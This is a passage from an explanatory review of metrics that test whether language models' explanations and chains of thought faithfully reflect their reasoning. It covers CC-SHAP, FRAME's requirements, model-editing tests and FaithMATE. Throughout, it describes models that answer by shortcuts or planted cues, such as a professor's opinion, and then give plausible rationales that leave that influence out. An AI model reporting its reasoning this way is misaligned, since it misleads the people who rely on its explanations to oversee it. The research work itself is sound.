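Take the model that answers "yes" to the horse question only because the question begins with "could", then writes about people riding horses. Its contributions might look like this:

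| | Could | Chuck Norris | ride | a horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rationale | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The cosine similarity between the two rows is 0.41, whereas identical rows would score 1. An evaluator would notice the shortcut from the low score and could use the table to find it.

Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 models from GPT-2 to Falcon 40B. On e-SNLI, scores for post-hoc explanations ranged only from −0.11 to 0.18, so the input influenced the answers and the explanations in largely unrelated ways. The Llama 2 and Mistral chat models usually scored higher than the versions without chat training. Unlike the 2025 follow-up to the CCT, the study found no clear relationship between scores and model size, but it tested far fewer models and used only 100 items per task.

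CC-SHAP has the advantage of working on models whose answers rarely change when the input is edited. GPT-2 almost never changed its answer in the editing tests, so some of those tests rated it 100% faithful. But a high CC-SHAP score wouldn't show that an explanation is true. The false explanation "Horses are too tall for people to ride" and the true one "People can ride horses" could draw on the same words in the question. A faithful explanation could also score low, since writing a grammatical sentence may require words that had no influence on the answer.

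### Self-consistency or faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank think that all of these tests, including their own, measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another rather than whether its explanations are faithful. A model could produce its answers with one set of parameters and its explanations with another, and the two could still match because training had made both plausible. On this view, consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't establish it, and showing that an explanation is faithful would require looking inside the model. Parcalabescu and Frank also found that different tests give very different results for the same model, and Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues found the same in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026).

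Siegel and colleagues give the best reply in their 2024 paper. They argue that if changing an input changes the model's output, the model's reasoning depends on that input in that context, whatever the internal mechanism is. The evaluator can then check whether the explanation mentions this dependence. They add that looking inside a model doesn't guarantee a sound test. One method searched a model's internal activations for features that track whether a statement is true, but later researchers found that it often picked up unrelated features instead.

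This reply is convincing when a rationale fails the test. If a word changed the answer and the rationale doesn't mention it, the rationale has left out a real influence, whatever we later learn about the model's parameters. The reply is less convincing when a rationale passes, because the rationale could name the right influence without being reliably connected to the process that made it influential. For example, a model might mention "joyous" because an unexpected adjective stands out, or cite a professor because people often do. Atanasova and colleagues also accept this limit, and treat their tests as ways to find unfaithful explanations, not to certify faithful ones.

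Even with that limit, the tests can expose omissions that a careful reader would miss. In an example from Siegel and colleagues, an older man is sweeping the ground while another person enters a building, and Qwen2.5 72B is asked whether the man is outdoors. It first assigns 99.8% probability to the answer that the text doesn't settle the question, because he could be sweeping inside. When the building is described as "greyish", the model assigns 93.8% probability to his being outdoors, and its explanation is that sweeping the ground implies this. The explanation supports the recorded answer and sounds reasonable, but the man was sweeping in both versions and only the description of the building changed.

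## Testing the metrics themselves

Researchers usually validate a metric by comparing its scores with answers they already know. For example, they test a spam filter on emails that people have sorted by hand. Nobody has a set of rationales already labeled faithful or unfaithful, so when two metrics disagree about a rationale, researchers have no label to check them against.

### Substitutes for the correct answers

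Researchers have tried five substitutes, each with its own weakness:

| Substitute | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rationales built to be good or bad | Jiang and colleagues' leaky rationales, or the ones Chen and colleagues forced a model to write for answers it had rejected | They may be easier to tell apart than real rationales |
| Requirements for any good metric | Reversing a rationale's meaning should change its score | The requirement may be wrong |
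| Agreement with people | The ratings used to check REV and RORA | People can't see what moved the model |
| Agreement between metrics | Parcalabescu and Frank's comparison of faithfulness tests | Metrics can share a fault |
| Models engineered to have a known reason | A model edited to accept a false fact | The edit may not work as intended |

Agreement with people is a reasonable check on a metric of plausibility. For faithfulness, researchers have to rely on the other four.

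### Three requirements

*FRAME* sets requirements for metrics that score a rationale by how much it helps a simulator predict the model's answer. It compares four versions of this score, all using T5-Base:

- **Own simulator:** the explained model predicts its own answers.
- **Gold labels:** separate simulators learn to predict the dataset's answers, as in RQ.
- **Predicted labels:** separate simulators learn to predict the explained model's answers, much as in LAS but without the leakage adjustment.
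- **From scratch:** the simulators also learn the explained model's answers, but start with random weights and so know no language beforehand.

The last version is the paper's own proposal. Its purpose is to stop a simulator's earlier knowledge from obscuring what the rationale contributes.

The first requirement is that a metric should give its highest score to a "reference rationale", which is the model's answer itself, such as "yes" for the horse question. Nothing is more consistent with an answer than the answer itself. The researchers divided the simulator's accuracy with the reference by its accuracy with other texts, including the model's own rationale and the human one. An average ratio above 1 favours the reference.

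The second requirement is that the score should change when the meaning changes, but not when only the wording does. On e-SNLI, the researchers replaced "contradiction" either with a paraphrase such as "The hypothesis conflicts with the premise", which should not affect the score, or with a different label, which should change it a lot.

The third is that the reference's score should not depend on the explained model's accuracy. To test this, the researchers trained the model on less data or on partly wrong labels, tried three model sizes, and compared the questions it got right with those it got wrong.

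The table gives one result for each requirement on e-SNLI and version 1.0 of CoS-E. The last two columns for each dataset are in percentage points.

| Version | e-SNLI: ratio | Effect of wrong label | Gap between right and wrong answers | CoS-E: ratio | Effect of wrong label | Gap between right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own simulator | 1.45 | 12.5 | 6.8 | 0.85 | 26.9 | 23.4 |
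| Gold labels | 1.01 | 40.5 | 20.2 | 1.33 | 83.1 | 27.6 |
| Predicted labels | 1.01 | 5.2 | 33.0 | 1.33 | 15.1 | 23.2 |
| From scratch | 1.15 | 40.8 | 1.9 | 2.04 | 26.2 | 5.4 |

None of the first three versions meets all three requirements. A model that acts as its own simulator always predicts its answer from the question alone, so no rationale can score above zero. The version trained on predicted labels hardly reacts to a wrong label on e-SNLI. The version trained on gold labels reacts most strongly on CoS-E, but its scores depend heavily on whether the model was right. All versions except the first handle rewording well.

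The version trained from scratch does best on the first and third requirements, but partly because its simulators are so weak. On e-SNLI, which has three labels, the reference raised their accuracy by 54.8 points, so their accuracy from the question alone was at most 45.2%. On CoS-E, a simulator that always chose the option given in the rationale would fall from 100% to 0% accuracy when that option was wrong. These simulators fell by only 26 points, so they had not learned to follow even a bare answer reliably. They would presumably do worse with a rationale like "Horses are bigger than people", which takes some knowledge of language and horses to use.

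A small study with people has the same problem. Five annotators predicted answers to 50 CoS-E questions, once in plain English and once with every letter moved one place along the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". The code was meant to make people resemble simulators without language knowledge. The reference rationale raised their accuracy by 51.6 points in English and 71.6 in code. But anyone can match a coded answer in the rationale to the identical coded option without understanding either, so the study shows that people can recognise a copied answer, not that the metric can identify a good reason.

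### A leaking rationale meets the first requirement

The reference rationale is a pure case of label leakage, so the first requirement favours the kind of rationale that REV and RORA are designed to discount. On StrategyQA, RQ scored bare answers well above the human facts, which meets the requirement. RORA scored the human facts higher, as Jiang and colleagues designed it to, and therefore fails the requirement.

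The requirement is reasonable for a metric of how clearly a rationale supports a label, but wrong for a metric of new information, which should give a score of zero to a rationale that only states the answer. *FRAME* treats leakage as a separate issue and concedes that its reference rationales reveal very little about how a model reasons. It concludes that future work should move beyond metrics of this kind.

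The third requirement is also open to question. A simulator with the background knowledge that people ride horses will already predict the answer "yes", so reading "yes" improves its prediction much less than reading "no" does when the model gives that answer. A metric of improvement will therefore give the reference a higher score when the model is wrong. This complicates comparisons between models of different accuracy, but it isn't a measurement error.

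The second requirement seems the most useful, and researchers could apply it to ordinary rationales. For example, changing "People can ride horses" to "People cannot ride horses" should lower the score for "yes". The experiments changed only bare labels, so they don't show whether any of the four versions would pass that test.

### Editing a model's knowledge

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) control the model as well as the text. They edit one copy of a model to treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. When asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" should be a more faithful explanation of the first copy's answer than "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer".

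A metric scores both explanations for the same copy. Its causal diagnosticity is the share of such pairs that it ranks correctly, with half a point for each tie:

D = (pairs where the faithful explanation scores higher + ½ × ties) / all pairs

If a metric ranks 60 of 100 pairs correctly and 20 incorrectly, and ties on the other 20, D is 0.70. Random scores would give 0.5.

The pairs come from four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects of a given kind and answering StrategyQA questions that need several steps. In the counting task, one copy might treat an apple as a fruit and a dog as an animal, and the other the reverse. Both find two fruits among an apple, a dog and a grape, but the first counts the apple and the grape, while the second counts the dog and the grape.

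Most of the metrics test a chain of thought by changing it, using four methods from Lanham and colleagues:

- **Early Answering** cuts the chain short.
- **Filler Tokens** replaces it with dots.
- **Adding Mistakes** puts an error into the chain and lets the model continue from there.
- **Paraphrasing** rewords the chain and lets the model continue.

The first three metrics assume that damaging a faithful chain should make the original answer less likely. If the answer's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.60 when dots replace the chain, the score is 0.30. Paraphrasing is scored in the opposite direction, because rewording a chain should not change the answer.

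The first version of the paper, from February 2025, tested Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The table ranks the metrics by their average over the eight model-task combinations. Counterfactual Edits is Atanasova and colleagues' insertion test with random words.

| Metric | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
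| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Early Answering | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Simulatability | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Counterfactual Edits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most averages were close to chance (0.5). Paraphrasing was the most consistent metric, but it exceeded chance by a statistically significant margin in only five of the eight combinations. No metric did so on the StrategyQA questions.

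The last two scores are misleadingly low because the first version counted ties as failures. Both metrics have only a few possible values, so two explanations often tie. A tie means the metric can't distinguish the explanations, which is different from ranking them wrongly.

The published version, from November 2025, gives ties half a point and leaves out Counterfactual Edits. It finds Filler Tokens the most reliable metric overall, although the best choice still varies by task and model. It also finds that scores based on changes in probability usually separate the pairs better than yes/no scores, but are more sensitive to noise. Results also depend heavily on whether a metric counts only falls in the answer's probability or changes in either direction. Because scoring details matter so much, neither version's ranking is a safe basis for choosing one metric for every purpose.

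### Whether the edits worked

The reliability of this test depends on how well the model edits work. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. The explanation that matches an edit should have lower perplexity under the edited model than the other explanation. This was true for nearly all the fact-checking pairs, but for fewer than half of the analogies.

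The analogies also produced CC-SHAP's most extreme scores, 0.94 for Gemma's chains of thought and 0.32 for Qwen's. Without that task, CC-SHAP's average for chains of thought falls to 0.54, and Paraphrasing ranks first with 0.56.

In most of the experiments, "editing" meant putting the new fact in the prompt. A sentence that repeats a fact from the prompt is bound to be less surprising to the model, so a good perplexity result doesn't prove that the model used the fact to answer. In the analogy task, for example, one copy of the model has Paris as the capital of France, while the other has Lyon as the capital but still places Paris in France. Both can complete "Athens is to Greece as Paris is to ___". But the first copy may also have relied only on Paris being in France, in which case the supposedly faithful explanation about capitals is wrong.

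The fact-checking pairs are safer. There is no obvious reason why a model edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher would treat her as a lawyer, so the explanation that calls her a lawyer should be less faithful, even if the one that calls her a researcher is incomplete.

Zaman and Srivastava wrote most of the explanations to fit the edits. When Qwen wrote its own, the scores were generally lower, and in the analogy and counting tasks its explanations often did not mention the edit. Changing the model's weights instead of its prompt also lowered the scores. The results under these conditions correlated at 0.90 or more with the main results, but much of that correlation could come from two metrics that score near zero in every condition.

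Filler Tokens may also succeed mostly because it measures how strongly each explanation supports the answer, not because of the dots. If two explanations are equally long, replacing either with dots leaves the same text, so the answer has the same probability afterwards. The metric then only compares the answer's probability under each original explanation, which resembles the stripped-down version of RORA with the edited model as the reader.

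### Training on one metric and measuring the others

If several metrics measure the same property, training a model to improve on one should improve the others. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) proposed testing this by training a model on one kind of explanation and checking whether other kinds also became more faithful. If they did, that would be some reason to trust the model's free-text explanations, which are harder to check.

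Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, apply this idea to metrics for chains of thought. Their framework, FaithMATE, has a model write several chains for each question, and one metric picks the best and worst. The model then trains either on the best chain alone or on the pair, learning to make the better chain more likely than the worse one. Finally, the researchers measure the change on every metric:

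transfer from metric i to metric j = score on j after training on i − score on j before training

The experiments used Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with multiple-choice questions about science (OpenBookQA) and logic (LogiQA). The six metrics were Lanham and colleagues' four, CC-SHAP, and a test that changes the model's parameters. CC-SHAP was too slow to train on, so it served only for measurement.

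The parameter test, from Tutek and colleagues, makes the model unlearn the knowledge in one step of the chain, then checks whether the answer changes. Sun and colleagues score a chain by the share of its steps that change the answer when unlearned, so a four-step chain with one such step gets 0.25. The test can't detect an influence on the answer that the chain never mentions. It is also hard to use on mathematics, because making a model unlearn a number may disrupt unrelated calculations.

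Training on one of Lanham and colleagues' metrics improved another of the four in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If training had only random effects, about 36 would have improved, so the metrics have something in common, but not enough to substitute for one another. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B on OpenBookQA:

| Training | Early Answering | Adding Mistakes | Filler Tokens | Paraphrasing (best at 0) |
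|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| On Early Answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| On Adding Mistakes | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| On Filler Tokens | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| On Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Training on Adding Mistakes almost doubled the Adding Mistakes score, but it slightly lowered the Early Answering score and moved the Paraphrasing score further from zero. Training on Filler Tokens raised the Early Answering score more than training on Early Answering itself did.

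Across all models and datasets, training on Adding Mistakes worsened Paraphrasing results in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two metrics may conflict because Adding Mistakes rewards a model for reacting to changes in its chain, while Paraphrasing rewards it for staying stable. A model could in principle do well on both by reacting only to changes in meaning. But a model that ignored its chain would get a perfect Paraphrasing score, and one that reacted to any change would do well on the other three tests.

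Their experiments with combined models fit this account. When they added the parameter changes from the Early Answering and Filler Tokens models, both scores rose to about 0.38. Yet all six combinations they tried scored further from zero on Paraphrasing than the original model.

### How far the parameter test transfers

Sun and colleagues conclude that the parameter test is the better training target because its gains carry over more consistently to other metrics. Training on it improved the other metrics in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA, or 85% overall. Training on Lanham and colleagues' metrics improved the parameter score in 40 of 48 cases, or 83%.

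These two percentages are almost the same, and the first leaves out a Llama configuration on LogiQA where one training method worked poorly. Counting all five of its results as failures would make the first percentage 78%. The size of the gains is stronger evidence for the claim. Training on one of the four other metrics improved the parameter score by about 21% to 83% as much as training on the parameter score directly, depending on the metric and dataset. Even the largest gains were small. Training on Filler Tokens raised the parameter score on OpenBookQA by 0.04, so about four more steps in every hundred affected the answer.

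Some of the transfer may come from better answers or better arguments rather than more faithful reports. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose in every configuration. In one example, the question was how to improve one's health. Before training, Qwen chose "a spa trip" but wrote that the benefits of a spa might not amount to better health. After training, it chose the same answer and argued that a spa trip provides rest, which is good for health. The second chain supports the answer much better, but that doesn't show it more accurately describes how Qwen chose that answer. Training other copies on randomly chosen chains would help show how much of the improvement comes from selecting chains by faithfulness score.

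### A broken metric or a different question?

In a thesis that includes FaithMATE, Sun presents it as a way to examine how reliable faithfulness metrics are. The FaithMATE paper claims only to measure whether metrics agree after training, and Sun and colleagues say that this does not verify that any of the metrics is valid.

Two metrics can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. If a professor's opinion in the prompt leads a model to argue for B and then choose B without mentioning the professor, damaging the argument would change the answer. The chain would therefore pass Lanham and colleagues' tests, but it would fail a test of whether the model acknowledged the professor. For this reason, Zaman and Srivastava, in their paper on planted cues, warn against relying on acknowledgement alone and recommend adding tests that damage the chain.

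Noise can also make two metrics of the same property disagree. If each metric's scores correlate at only 0.5 with its own scores on a second run, the two metrics will correlate at only about 0.5, even if they measure the same thing. An evaluator should therefore repeat each measurement before concluding from a low correlation that faithfulness has several parts.

Agreement between metrics doesn't guarantee that they are valid either, since LAS and RQ can both give a rationale a higher score for restating the answer. Testing a metric on a model whose reason for its answer is known gives stronger evidence. In the first version's fact-checking task, where the edits seemed to work, Filler Tokens scored the more faithful explanation higher in 82% of pairs for Qwen but only 28% for Gemma. The Gemma result is hard to attribute to some other aspect of faithfulness, because the known difference between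 the explanations was whether they matched the edit.

Existing edits leave out the hardest case, in which an unfaithful rationale is more persuasive than the faithful one. The explanations that call Rihanna a researcher and a lawyer, for example, are equally good arguments for "no". Researchers could test the harder case by training a model to take the shortcut from the horse example and answer "yes" to every question that begins with "could". A metric that mainly rewards good arguments would then give the facts about horses a higher score than the faithful rationale about the first word, even if it had done well on the Rihanna explanations.
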